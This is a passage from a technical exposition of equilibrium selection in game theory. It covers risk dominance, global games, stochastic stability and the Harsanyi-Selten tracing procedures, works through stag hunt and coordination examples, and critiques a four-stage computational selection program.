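4. **Payoff monotonicity.** Suppose A dominates B or neither dominates. If one player's payoff at A then rises and all other payoffs stay the same, A dominates B.

Van Damme outlines the proof that only the product rule satisfies all four axioms. The players' best replies depend only on the thresholds r₁ and r₂, so by the third axiom, risk dominance also depends only on r₁ and r₂.

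If the thresholds add up to 1, some symmetric game in which the players have opposed preferences has the same thresholds. For thresholds of 1/4 and 3/4, that game is the battle of the sexes. If both thresholds are 1/2, adding bonuses that depend only on the other player's action can make the players' preferences opposed without changing their best replies. By the second axiom, neither equilibrium dominates the other in any of these games.

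If r₁ + r₂ is less than 1, we can start from a game in which player 2 has the same threshold but player 1's threshold is 1 − r₂, so that neither equilibrium dominates. Raising player 1's payoff at A increases a₁ and lowers player 1's threshold. We raise this payoff until the threshold falls to r₁. By the fourth axiom, A then dominates B.

If r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1, raising player 1's payoff at A can bring the sum down to 1, where neither equilibrium dominates. But if A had dominated B before the increase, or if neither had dominated, the fourth axiom would require A to dominate B afterwards. So B must have dominated A before the increase.

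The symmetry axiom follows from the requirement that expectations depend only on a game's structure. Best-reply invariance is easier to dispute, because it means that the bonuses that can reverse payoff dominance in the stag hunt have no effect. Someone who thinks players care how good an equilibrium is for everyone would reject this axiom.

The proof works because two thresholds describe all the best replies in these games. Selten's *An axiomatic theory of a risk dominance measure for bipolar games* (1995) extended the approach to some games with more than two players. In those larger games, each player still has two actions and uses a different one in each of the two strict equilibria. The advantage of one action over the other changes linearly with the probabilities of the other players' actions. Selten's measure required 11 axioms.

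### Payoffs observed with small errors

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, arrive at the same rule from different assumptions. In what they call a global game, chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small error. The players reason only by eliminating dominated strategies, without any rule for comparing equilibria.

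Van Damme works through an example game with one unknown number, x. When x = 2, the game is the stag hunt. The table gives a player's own payoffs.

| | Other plays risky | Other plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 4 | 0 |
| Safe | x + 1 | x |

Before observing anything, the players consider all values of x from −1 to 4 equally likely. Each player then observes x plus an error. The two errors are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value between −ε and ε, where ε is small.

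Let q be the probability that the other player plays risky. Playing risky yields 4q on average and playing safe yields x + q, so safe is better if x is greater than 3q. Since q lies between 0 and 1, if x is above 3, safe is better whatever the other player does, and if x is below 0, risky is always better. If x is between 0 and 3, the game has two strict equilibria.

A player's best estimate of x is their own observation, so both players play safe when they observe more than 3. Suppose the players have worked out that they will both play safe at every observation above some boundary d, starting with d = 3. A player who observes exactly d thinks that the other player's observation is equally likely to be above or below d. The other player therefore plays risky with probability at most 1/2, and 3q is at most 3/2. If d is above 3/2, playing safe is strictly better at d and at observations slightly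 below it. The players can therefore lower the boundary and repeat this until it reaches 3/2.

The same reasoning works upwards from 0. If both players play risky at every observation below a boundary, a player at the boundary expects the other to play risky with probability at least 1/2. Playing risky is then better if the boundary is below 3/2. The two boundaries meet at 3/2, so each player plays risky after observing less than 3/2 and safe after observing more.

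The product rule gives the same threshold. The deviation loss is 4 − (x + 1) = 3 − x when both play risky and x when both play safe. The second loss is larger exactly when x > 3/2, so the players play safe in the ordinary stag hunt, where x = 2.

Reaching this conclusion can take many rounds of reasoning. If the largest possible error is 0.1, the first round lowers the upper boundary from 3 to about 2.86, the second lowers it to about 2.74, and only the fourteenth lowers it past 2. A player who observes 2 knows that x is between 1.9 and 2.1 and that both players would get 4 by playing risky, but needs all fourteen rounds to rule out playing risky. Smaller errors require more rounds because each round lowers the boundary by less. Van Damme and Carlsson admit that Rousseau, whose story they formalize, credited his hunters with much less rationality.

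The model nevertheless justifies the product rule better than an assumption about beliefs would. In a symmetric game, the rule selects the best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to play either strategy. In the model, this probability of 1/2 comes from the players' information, because a player at the boundary cannot tell which of them has observed the higher number. Van Damme and Carlsson contrast this with the approach of Harsanyi and Selten, who simply assume a particular form of uncertainty.

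Van Damme and Carlsson prove the result for two-player, two-action games in general. The result depends little on the players' initial beliefs or on how the errors are distributed, as long as the players consider it possible that either action is dominant. Without that possibility, the elimination usually cannot start. In *Two-Player Binary Global Games without Dominance Solvable States*, Park and Smyrniotis identify cases where it can, because discrete jumps in the payoffs and uncertainty about the other player together make an action dominant.

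The type of error matters much more than its size. Van Damme and Carlsson show this with a second version of the stag hunt, in which each hunter may independently come across a hare. Suppose two hunters each get 1 if they catch the stag together and 0 from trying alone, while giving up is worth 0.9. Each hunter has a 5% chance of seeing a hare, and leaving to catch it is worth more than 1. If each expects the other to stay unless a hare appears, staying yields 0.95 on average, which is more than 0.9, so hunting the stag is still an equilibrium even though giving up is far less risky. Both hunters always giving up is also an equilibrium, so errors of this type don't select between the two.

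The difference is that a hunter who sees a hare learns nothing about what the other hunter has seen. In the global game, a player with a high observation knows that the other player's observation is probably high too, which is why doubt can spread from extreme cases to moderate ones. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right model depends on the situation, so the result is a weaker defence of a theory meant to apply to every game without further information.

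Public information can also undo the selection. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, summarize criticism that the result requires private observations to be precise enough relative to public ones. A market price that everyone sees may give the players a common signal to coordinate on, and the game then has several equilibria again.

With more players or actions, small errors can still lead to a single outcome. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves this for games in which each player gains more from a higher action when the others also choose higher actions. But the outcome can depend on fine details of the errors. For stag hunts, Van Damme and Carlsson compare four selection rules, including their own and Harsanyi and Selten's, and find that all four agree for two players but generally differ for more.

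### Populations that learn and make mistakes

Two papers from 1993 support risk dominance without assuming that players reason about each other. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob) models a finite population that plays a game repeatedly. Strategies that are currently doing well become more common, but in any period some players may change strategy at random. In *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young), different people play the game over time, and each chooses a best reply to incomplete information about past play but occasionally makes a mistake. When these random changes or mistakes are very rare, the population typically plays one equilibrium almost all the time.

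In games with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria, this is the risk-dominant equilibrium. Van Damme's explanation is that a larger set of beliefs supports it, so the population can reach it more easily and mistakes are less likely to dislodge it.

Suppose 100 people play the stag hunt against random opponents and, apart from occasional mistakes, each chooses the best reply to what the population did in the previous period. If everyone is playing safe, about two thirds have to switch by mistake at the same time before playing risky becomes the better reply, whereas if everyone is playing risky, just over a third have to switch before playing safe does. As mistakes become rarer, a shift from safe to risky becomes far less likely than a shift from risky to safe, so the population spends nearly all its time playing safe.

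But "nearly all its time" may hold only over an extremely long span. If each person makes a mistake with probability 1%, the chance that at least 34 of the 100 do so in the same period is less than 1 in 10⁴¹, so a population that starts with everyone playing risky will in practice stay there. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Glenn Ellison's work on this problem and his later finding that the wait is shorter if populations can move through a series of nearby states.

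The same paper cites a more basic objection by Bergin and Lipman. If the probability of a mistake can differ between situations, any stable state can be the one that survives, given suitable probabilities. The evolutionary argument for risk dominance therefore depends on how people make mistakes, as do the perturbed games in the 1988 theory. The argument also fits Nash's "mass action" interpretation better than it fits the single meetings that Harsanyi and Selten's theory addresses.

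### The risk index in the four-stage version

Manning and Horton use a different formula. In the third stage of their program, if several components with a symmetric equilibrium remain, the program calculates an index for one symmetric equilibrium from each and selects the component with the smallest value. Let Uᵢⱼ be a player's payoff from action i when the other player chooses action j, and let σᵢ be the probability of action i in the equilibrium. The index is

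R(σ) = Σ σᵢσⱼ [Uᵢᵢ − Uⱼᵢ][Uᵢᵢ − Uᵢⱼ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of different actions i and j.

In a pure equilibrium, only one action has positive probability, so every product σᵢσⱼ of two different actions' probabilities is zero, which makes the index zero too. The two pure equilibria of a stag hunt therefore tie whatever the payoffs are, and only their order in the program's list can break the tie.

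The second bracket is a separate problem. The first, Uᵢᵢ − Uⱼᵢ, is a deviation loss, the amount a player loses by switching alone to j when both had chosen i. In a symmetric game, it is the same for both players. But the second, Uᵢᵢ − Uᵢⱼ, is the amount a player loses when the other player switches, and this does not affect the player's own best reply.

The next table compares the ordinary stag hunt with a version in which each player gets a bonus of 6 whenever the other plays risky. The bonus does not change best replies or deviation losses, so the same equilibrium is risk dominant in both games. Each player plays risky with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium of either game.

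| | Ordinary stag hunt | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from playing risky | 4, 0 | 10, 0 |
| Payoffs from playing safe | 3, 2 | 9, 2 |
| Deviation losses (risky, safe) | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Index of "both play risky" | 0 | 0 |
| Index of "both play safe" | 0 | 0 |
| Index of the mixed equilibrium | 4/9 | −8/9 |

In the game with the bonus, σᵢσⱼ is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. In the term that starts from playing risky, the brackets are 10 − 9 = 1 and 10 − 0 = 10, and their product is 10. In the term that starts from playing safe, the brackets are 2 − 0 = 2 and 2 − 9 = −7, and their product is −14. The index is therefore 2/9 × (10 − 14) = −8/9.

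All three equilibria would reach this stage only if the payoff filter protected every symmetric component. The program would then select the mixed one, which gives each player an expected payoff of 20/3, compared with 10 if both played risky. Neither of Harsanyi and Selten's criteria supports this choice. In the ordinary stag hunt, the mixed equilibrium would lose to both pure ones, and the program would choose between those two by their order in the list.

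Even if the filter removes the mixed equilibrium, the index fails in the cases where comparing equilibria by risk would be useful. In the next game, both pure equilibria have a payoff of 4, so the filter keeps both.

| | Other plays first action | Other plays second action |
|---|---|---|
| First action | 4 | 0 |
| Second action | 3 | 4 |

Each player's deviation loss is 1 at the first equilibrium and 4 at the second, so the products are 1 and 16. The first action is the better choice only if a player is more than 80% confident that the other will choose it too, while the second always yields at least 3. The 1988 theory selects the second equilibrium by risk dominance. The index is zero for both, so Manning and Horton's program would select whichever equilibrium came first.

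Replacing the second bracket with the correct deviation loss would make each term a square. A mixed equilibrium could then no longer score below zero, but all pure equilibria would still tie at zero. To apply the product rule, the program would have to compare equilibria in pairs, using the deviation loss at each, instead of scoring each equilibrium separately.

These results follow from the formula in Manning and Horton's appendix, but only their code could confirm that the program uses it. If it does, the third stage never compares two pure equilibria by risk. Any selection at that stage comes from the symmetry filter, the order of the list, or an index value that does not measure risk dominance.

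## Tracing from initial beliefs to an equilibrium

The 1988 theory uses the tracing procedure to compare equilibria by risk in games too large for the product of deviation losses. It also uses tracing to find a candidate in each primitive formation and to break ties at the end.

Tracing starts from a prior, the mixed strategies that the players initially expect of one another. If every player chose a best reply to the prior, their choices would often contradict it. The procedure adjusts plans and expectations together until they agree.

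### Following an equilibrium from t = 0 to t = 1

Harsanyi and Selten's simpler version is called linear tracing. Let p be the prior and s the strategies that the players plan to use. For each number t from 0 to 1, the procedure replaces player i's payoff with

t·uᵢ(s) + (1 − t)·uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ).

At t = 0, each player only needs a best reply to the prior, because the others' plans don't matter yet. At t = 1, the players face the original game. The procedure starts at the equilibrium for t = 0, follows it continuously through the games in between, and selects the equilibrium it reaches at t = 1. Van Damme interprets t as the players' degree of confidence in the current plans.

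In a two-player game, mixing the payoffs has the same effect as mixing beliefs. Each player acts as if the other will follow the prior with probability 1 − t and the current plan with probability t.

In the stag hunt, playing risky is the better choice if the other player does so with probability above 2/3. Suppose that under the prior, player 1 plays risky with probability 1/2 and player 2 with probability 4/5. At t = 0, player 1 expects player 2 to play risky with probability 4/5, so he plays risky. Player 2 expects player 1 to play risky with probability only 1/2, so she plays safe. These plans are not an equilibrium of the stag hunt, so one of the players has to switch before t reaches 1.

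- Player 2 plans to play safe, so player 1's estimate that player 2 will play risky falls to (4/5)(1 − t). It reaches 2/3 at t = 1/6.
- Player 1 plans to play risky, so player 2's estimate that player 1 will do so rises to (1/2)(1 − t) + t. It would reach 2/3 at t = 1/3.

Player 1 therefore switches first. At t = 1/6, player 1 is indifferent between risky and safe, and the path runs through every mixture of the two, from certainly risky to certainly safe. Once both players plan to play safe, a higher t only strengthens their reasons to do so, and the path ends with both playing safe.

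A slightly different prior can reverse the result. If player 1's prior probability of playing risky is 5/8 instead of 1/2, player 2's estimate reaches 2/3 at t = 1/9. Player 2 then switches to risky before player 1 stops playing it, and the path ends at "both play risky".

No player has to switch strategies if the best replies to the prior already form a strict equilibrium. Each player's strategy is then the best reply both to the prior and to the others' plans, so it remains the best reply for every t. In the stag hunt, this happens whenever both prior probabilities are above 2/3 or both are below 2/3.

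*Two Simple Proofs of the Feasibility of the Linear Tracing Procedure* (2000) gives direct proofs that linear tracing is always feasible, meaning that at least one path connects t = 0 to t = 1. For almost all priors, there is only one such path.

### When the path branches

The exceptions are priors for which two players want to switch at the same moment. If player 1's prior probability of playing risky is 3/5 and player 2's is still 4/5, both players' estimates reach 2/3 at t = 1/6. The path can then continue in three ways. If player 1 switches, the path leads to "both play safe", and if player 2 switches, it leads to "both play risky". If both start to mix, player 1 plays risky with probability 3/5 + 1/(15t) and player 2 with probability 4/5 − 2/(15t), and at t = 1 they reach the mixed equilibrium, where both probabilities are 2/3. Linear tracing therefore connects this prior to all three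 equilibria and does not select one.

Harsanyi and Selten's logarithmic tracing procedure removes the ambiguity by adding a term to each player's payoff:

ε(1 − t)αᵢ × (the sum of ln sᵢ(a) over all of player i's actions a).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so every player gives every action at least a small probability. Because the constant αᵢ is the largest difference that player i's own choice can make to their payoff, changing the unit of one player's payoffs has no effect. With the extra term, the game at t = 0 has exactly one equilibrium. The procedure follows the path from that equilibrium to t = 1 with ε fixed, then lets ε go to zero.

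In the battle of the sexes, suppose the prior gives each player a probability of 1/2 of insisting on their own favourite event. Insisting is the better choice if the other player insists with probability below 3/4, so both players initially plan to insist. As t increases, each player's estimate of the probability that the other will insist rises as 1/2 + t/2, reaching 3/4 at t = 1/2. Beyond that point, each player prefers to give way if the other still plans to insist, but prefers to insist if the other plans to give way. The linear path therefore branches towards both pure equilibria and the mixed one. The logarithmic path starts with both players using the same strategy, and it stays symmetric because the formula treats them identically. It therefore ends at the mixed equilibrium, as the 1988 theory requires.

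Van Damme states that logarithmic tracing also leads to the mixed equilibrium when the path branches in the stag hunt, but his formula leads to "both play safe". Just after t = 1/6, player 1's incentive to switch grows twice as fast as player 2's, because player 1's estimate is moving from 4/5 towards 0 and player 2's only from 3/5 towards 1. With a weight of 0.001 on the logarithms, the only equilibrium at t = 1/6 + 0.0008 has player 1 playing safe with probability 0.48 and player 2 playing risky with probability 0.004. Player 1 is well into the switch when player 2 has hardly begun, so the path continues to "both play safe". Smaller weights give the same result.

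Harsanyi and Selten's original proof that their construction always works had gaps. Van Damme reports that Schanuel and colleagues pointed out in 1991 that continuing the equilibrium from t = 0 need not produce a curve, and that the endpoints need not converge as ε goes to zero. They then repaired the proof by showing that exactly one suitable curve exists for all but finitely many values of ε, and that the endpoints do converge. These finitely many exceptions don't matter once ε is small enough. Logarithmic tracing therefore always selects exactly one equilibrium, and it selects the same one as linear tracing whenever the linear path is unique.

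### The prior for a risk comparison

The choice of prior can decide the result, so a theory that uses tracing has to say where the prior comes from. To compare two equilibria by risk, Harsanyi and Selten first leave out any player who would do the same in both. They also drop actions outside the smallest formation that contains both equilibria, and simplify what remains. They then construct the prior from a hypothetical line of reasoning, which van Damme and Carlsson describe from the point of view of an outside observer:

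1. Each player believes that the others already know which of the two equilibria is the solution. The player gives probability z to the first equilibrium and 1 − z to the second.
2. The player chooses a best reply to this belief.
3. The observer doesn't know z, treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and assumes that different players' values are independent.

The prior probability of an action is therefore the share of z values for which it is the best reply. If tracing from this prior leads to one of the two equilibria, that equilibrium risk-dominates the other. If it leads elsewhere, neither risk-dominates the other.

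In the stag hunt, a player plays risky if z, the probability of the risky equilibrium, is above 2/3. The prior probability of playing risky is therefore 1/3. Against an opponent who plays risky with probability 1/3, each player prefers to play safe, so "both play safe" risk-dominates.

This agrees with the product rule in every game with two players, two actions and two strict equilibria. Let r₁ and r₂ be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 must assign to the other playing action A before they choose A themselves. Under the prior, player 1 plays A with probability 1 − r₁ and player 2 with probability 1 − r₂. Player 1 chooses A against this prior if 1 − r₂ > r₁, and player 2 does so if 1 − r₁ > r₂. Both conditions are equivalent to r₁ + r₂ < 1, which is the product rule in terms of beliefs. Unless the sum is exactly 1, the prior decides the comparison, because both players start at the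 same equilibrium and tracing keeps them there.

In the battle of the sexes, the thresholds for either pure equilibrium add up to 1. Each player insists on their preferred outcome for three quarters of the z values, so the prior is already the mixed equilibrium. Logarithmic tracing also ends at that equilibrium, and neither pure equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

### A comparison that needs tracing

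When players have a third action, their best replies to the prior may not form an equilibrium. Suppose two colleagues each choose file format A, file format B, or a converter that works fairly well with both. The table gives a player's own payoffs.

| | Other uses A | Other uses B | Other uses the converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format A | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Format B | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Converter | 6 | 6 | 2 |

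"Both use A" and "both use B" are strict equilibria with the same payoff. At either one, a player loses 2 by switching to the converter and 8 by switching to the other format, so comparing deviation losses would end in a tie.

To construct the prior, let z be the probability that the other colleague uses A. Format A is the best reply if z is above 3/4, format B if z is below 1/4, and the converter in between. The prior gives each option a probability equal to the length of its range, which is 1/4 for each format and 1/2 for the converter. Against this prior, A yields 3.5 on average, B yields 2 and the converter yields 4, so both colleagues start with the converter.

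But both using the converter is not an equilibrium. Against a colleague who uses it, A yields 3 and the converter only 2, so switching to A becomes worthwhile once t reaches 1/3. As one colleague becomes more likely to use A, A becomes more attractive to the other, so t has to fall to keep both indifferent while they switch. The path runs backwards from t = 1/3, where both use the converter, to t = 1/5, where both use A. It then runs forwards to t = 1 and ends at "both use A", which risk-dominates "both use B".

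Format A works better than format B with the converter, and this decides the outcome even though neither colleague uses the converter in either equilibrium. Tracing takes this into account because the colleagues consider the converter while they are still uncertain. However, the backward stretch doesn't fit well with the idea that t measures growing confidence, since the colleagues would have to become less confident halfway through.

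Risk dominance has another weakness in larger games. Van Damme notes that it can be cyclic, so that A risk-dominates B, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A. Pairwise comparisons then don't identify a least risky equilibrium, and the theory needs further rules to select an equilibrium.

### Stag hunts with many players

In the n-player stag hunt, a player who plays risky gets 1 if everyone else does too, and 0 otherwise. Playing safe always yields x, a number between 0 and 1. "All play risky" and "all play safe" are both strict equilibria.

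A player who gives probability z to "all play risky" plays risky if z is above x, so the prior probability of playing risky is 1 − x. The priors of different players are independent, so a player expects all n − 1 others to play risky with probability (1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹. "All play risky" therefore risk-dominates if

(1 − x)ⁿ⁻¹ > x.

If the inequality is reversed, "all play safe" risk-dominates. All players face the same situation and have the same best reply to the prior, so tracing again ends where it starts.

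The noisy-payoff model, in which each player observes x with a small error, gives a different threshold. For a player whose observation lies exactly at the boundary between playing risky and playing safe, the number of other players with lower observations is equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1. The chance that all the others have lower observations, and so play risky, is therefore 1/n. Playing risky is better only if x is below 1/n.

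With two players, both conditions require x to be below 1/2. With three players and x = 0.35, they give different results. Under the 1988 theory's prior, the chance that both others play risky is 0.65² = 0.4225, which is above 0.35, so "all play risky" risk-dominates. In the noisy-payoff model, the chance is 1/3, which is below 0.35, so everyone plays safe.

Van Damme and Carlsson also consider two rules by Werner Güth. One, from 1990, reduces the game to two players by assuming that everyone else copies the opponent, and then applies the product rule. The other, developed with Kalkofen, selects "all play risky" if playing risky is the better choice when each of the other players plays risky with probability 1/2. The table gives the value of x below which each rule selects "all play risky".

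| Rule | 2 players | 3 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule for a reduced game | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Risk dominance in the 1988 theory | 0.5 | 0.382 | 0.176 |
| Noisy payoffs | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| Others play risky with probability 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.002 |

Van Damme and Carlsson find it counterintuitive that the reduced game gives the same answer for any number of players, since a hunt that needs ten people is easier to spoil than one that needs two. The other three rules select the safe equilibrium in more cases as the group grows, but the rate of increase differs greatly among them.

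The 1988 theory can also select safe play where the noisy-payoff model selects risky play. Suppose that playing risky in the three-player game now pays 0.9 if exactly one other player does so too, and that x is 0.6. The prior probability of playing risky is then 0.4. Playing risky yields 0.4² × 1 + 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.592 on average, slightly less than the 0.6 from playing safe, so "all play safe" risk-dominates. In the noisy-payoff model, a player at the boundary thinks it equally likely that zero, one or two opponents will play risky. Playing risky then yields (0 + 0.9 + 1)/3 = 0.633 on average, so everyone plays risky.

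Van Damme connects the noisy-payoff rule to a function called a potential, which changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches actions. Suppose the players in the original n-player game switch from safe to risky one after another. The first n − 1 each lose x and the last gains 1 − x, so the potential changes by 1 − nx. The risky equilibrium therefore has the higher potential when x is below 1/n, and the noisy-payoff model selects the equilibrium with the higher potential. The 1988 theory's risk comparison doesn't always select that equilibrium when there are more than two players.

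### Güth's objection to correlated beliefs

To construct the prior, the 1988 theory assumes each player believes that the others will either all play their part in one equilibrium or all play their part in the other. According to Van Damme, Güth argued in 1985 that such correlated beliefs can misrepresent the strategic situation. Güth proposed that each player instead have a separate probability for each opponent, with the probabilities independent of one another and every value equally likely.

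This change reverses the result in the three-player stag hunt with x = 0.35. A player now plays risky only if the product of two independent probabilities is above 0.35, which happens with probability about 0.28, compared with 0.65 under Harsanyi and Selten's assumption. If each of a player's two opponents plays risky with probability 0.28, the chance that both do is only about 0.08, so everyone plays safe. Under Güth's prior, "all play risky" is selected only if x is below about 0.21. The change makes no difference with two players, because each has only one opponent.

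Harsanyi and Selten's assumption is partly reasonable, because if the theory has a unique solution and the other players already know it, they will all act on the same equilibrium. But every player reasons this way, so each wrongly believes that only they are uncertain. Güth's version does not assume that the others share knowledge, but it ignores any common reason they might have for choosing the same equilibrium. The games in Manning and Horton's sample have two players, so they cannot show which version is better.

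### How hard it is to follow the path

Following the path is easy in these examples because few players have to switch, but in general it can be extremely hard. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2018) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding the equilibrium that linear tracing selects is PSPACE-complete, even in two-player games and even if the players only need to find it approximately. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class, and nobody knows a fast method for solving any PSPACE-complete problem.

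The proof starts from a puzzle about a network in which each point has at most one arrow leading in and one leading out, so the network consists of separate lines, loops and isolated points. The task is to find the far end of the line that begins at a given point. A short program calculates the neighbours of any point, but the number of points is exponential in the length of their labels. Goldberg and colleagues turn each such puzzle into a game in which the tracing path follows the line, so the selected equilibrium shows where the line ends.

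Finding any equilibrium at all corresponds to an easier version of this puzzle, in which the end of any line will do. Anyone can check that a point is an end by looking at its neighbours, but nobody knows a quick way to check that it belongs to the right line without following the whole line. Likewise, it is easy to verify that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, but there may be no short proof that tracing selects it.

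Goldberg and colleagues also study the more general technique of following a solution while gradually changing the problem, and construct cases where the path reverses direction exponentially many times, compared with twice in the file-format game. Their results concern the hardest games of a given size, so they don't imply that tracing is slow in small games or in most games that economists use. But they raise a problem for the claim that rational players would reason their way to the selected equilibrium, because some games might require more reasoning than is feasible.

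Recent work tries to make path-following practical for games with several stages, where the main obstacle is the number of complete plans. A player who may face any one of ten separate decisions, each with two options, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans. The sequence form, a more compact description, lists the sequences of actions a player can take, which here are only the 20 single actions and the empty sequence. *A Sequence-Form Characterization and Differentiable Path-Following Computation of Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2025) extends both linear and logarithmic tracing to the sequence form for any number of players.

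Their methods are designed to select perfect equilibria, which survive small mistakes by the players. *A variant of Harsanyi's tracing procedures to select a perfect equilibrium* (2022) explains that ordinary linear tracing doesn't always select one when there are more than two players. In the variant, players therefore respond to a combination of the others' strategies in a perturbed game and a prior that gives every action positive probability. The 1988 theory avoids the problem by perturbing the game before tracing starts.

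### Logarithmic tracing without a prior

*Logarithmic Tracing and Equilibrium Selection in Asymmetric Coordination Games* uses logarithms in a different way from Harsanyi and Selten. In the games it covers, all players have the same list of actions. If everyone chooses action j, player i gets a positive payoff aᵢⱼ, and if their choices differ, everyone gets zero. Each player maximizes

λ × (expected payoff) + (the sum of the logarithms of the player's own probabilities).

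At λ = 0, payoffs have no effect and each player chooses every action with equal probability. The method then follows the equilibrium as λ grows without limit. For two players, it selects the action with the largest sum of square roots, √a₁ⱼ + √a₂ⱼ, if there is no tie.

This rule can disagree with risk dominance. Suppose one outcome gives 10 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and another gives 4 to each. The square roots of the payoffs add up to about 4.16 for the unequal outcome and 4 for the equal one, so the rule selects the unequal outcome. The products of the payoffs are 10 and 16, so the equal outcome risk-dominates.

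Harsanyi and Selten's procedure also selects the equal outcome if it starts from the same even mixture. Player 1 initially prefers the unequal outcome and player 2 the equal one. Player 1 switches at t = 3/7, before player 2 would at t = 3/5. The two methods differ in how they use the logarithms. Harsanyi and Selten shrink the logarithms' weight to zero at every point on the path, so the logarithms matter only where the path branches. In the newer method, the logarithms outweigh the payoffs at the start and affect the players' choices throughout.

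The square-root rule also depends on the units of each player's payoffs. If player 2's payoffs are multiplied by ten, the sums become about 6.3 for the originally unequal outcome and 8.3 for the other, which reverses the selection. Such changes of unit do not affect the selection in the 1988 theory.

With three or more players, the rule becomes more complicated. For each action j, the method calculates the highest value that

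t / [(1 + a₁ⱼt)(1 + a₂ⱼt)…(1 + aₙⱼt)]

reaches for any positive t, and selects the action for which this value is lowest. The paper gives an example in which one action pays 16, 1 and 1 to three players, and another pays 4.41 to each. The sums of square roots are 6 and 6.3, which favours equal payoffs. But the highest values are about 0.03340 and 0.03359, so the method selects the action that pays 16, 1 and 1.

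### Logit tracing in the four-stage version

The last stage of Manning and Horton's program uses a third type of path. They run Gambit's logit tracing, which, as Gambit's *Quantal response equilibria* explains, follows a branch of "logit quantal response" equilibria and returns the approximate Nash equilibrium at its end. In a logit equilibrium, players choose better actions more often but not always. The probability of an action is proportional to

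exp(λ × the action's expected payoff against the others' current strategies).

At λ = 0, all actions are equally likely. As λ rises, players respond more precisely to payoff differences, and in the limit they choose only best replies.

*A dynamic homotopy interpretation of the logistic quantal response equilibrium correspondence* describes this path as analogous to Harsanyi and Selten's tracing. In the stag hunt, both paths start at an even mixture and end with both players playing safe. Against an opponent who is equally likely to play either action, playing safe yields more, so its probability rises above 1/2 as soon as λ is positive. This makes playing safe even more attractive to the other player.

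But players respond differently in the two procedures. In Harsanyi and Selten's, players have a prior about each other and choose a best reply to a mixture of that prior and current plans. The analyst can choose any prior, and it keeps some influence until t reaches 1. In logit tracing, players respond only to each other's current strategies, but imprecisely. *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) expresses a logit response as a compromise between getting a high expected payoff and staying close to a reference strategy. In the standard logit model, the reference strategy is an even mixture. Manning and Horton call this mixture a uniform prior, but it is not a belief about what the other player will do.

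The distinction can change the selection, even in a symmetric game. For example, we can add a third action, Z, to the game from the risk comparison in which two pure equilibria both give a payoff of 4. We call the original actions X and Y. The table gives a player's own payoffs.

| | Other plays X | Other plays Y | Other plays Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

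Z is never a best reply. With a prior of 1/3 on each action, X yields 10/3 on average, Y yields 7/3 and Z yields 0, so both players start with X in Harsanyi and Selten's procedure. "Both play X" is a strict equilibrium, so the path stays there until tracing ends at t = 1.

Logit tracing also favours X at first, but only while the other player chooses Z fairly often. At λ = 0.3, the probability of Z has fallen to 0.18, and Y is slightly more likely than X. At λ = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.30 for X and 0.59 for Y, and the path goes on to "both play Y". The 1988 theory also selects "both play Y", because it removes Z first and then finds Y less risky than X. If Manning and Horton had run linear tracing from an even mixture of all actions, they would have got the other equilibrium. Their program wouldn't trace in this game, because it returns a pure symmetric equilibrium as soon as one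 wins the earlier comparisons.

When the program traces, it uses the full game, not just the component selected in the earlier stages. The path can therefore end at an equilibrium that the payoff filter deleted, as happens under the printed rule in the battle of the sexes. The program then gives the column player the same strategy as the row player. Manning and Horton include this step to correct small numerical differences. It should change almost nothing, because the game and the starting point are both symmetric.

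## When the last step is needed and how often each step decides

The 1988 theory uses tracing as a final step if the payoff and risk comparisons leave more than one candidate. The procedure compares the candidates, keeps those that the others dominate least, and repeats this with the survivors until the list stops shrinking. If one candidate remains, it is the solution. Otherwise, the procedure takes the centroid of the remaining candidates as a prior and traces from it. The resulting equilibrium replaces the group and is then compared with the candidates eliminated in the previous round.

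### Ties between mirror images

The battle of the sexes requires the last step because neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance selects between its two pure equilibria. Each player insists on their preferred outcome in one equilibrium and gives way in the other, so the centroid, which averages the two equilibria, has each player insisting with probability 1/2.

From this prior, the linear path branches at t = 1/2, and the logarithmic version takes the middle branch. Along that branch, each player must remain indifferent, which requires the estimate (1 − t)/2 + tq to stay at 3/4, where q is the probability that the other player currently plans to insist. Solving for q gives

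q = 1/2 + 1/(4t).

This falls from 1 at t = 1/2 to 3/4 at t = 1, which is the mixed equilibrium.

The tie occurs only because the two products are exactly equal. If player 1's payoff from their favourite outcome were 3.1 instead of 3, the products would be 3.1 and 3, and risk dominance would select that outcome without any further tracing. Mitzkewitz describes such ties as degenerate cases, but they are routine in symmetric games. Any asymmetric equilibrium of a symmetric two-player game has a mirror image in which the players swap strategies. Neither equilibrium can risk-dominate the other, and neither can be better for both players. So if one survives the comparisons, the other does too, and the 1988 theory has to use the tracing procedure.

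The four-stage version avoids this work if its payoff filter keeps the mixed equilibrium, because its symmetry filter then discards the two pure ones.

### Risk comparisons that form a circle

A group of candidates can also survive because each of them loses to another. Van Damme gives an example in his 1990 paper. The game is the same as his other four-action game, in which payoff and risk dominance both disagree with repeated elimination, except that a player gets 2 instead of 1 when both play B. The table shows a player's own payoffs.

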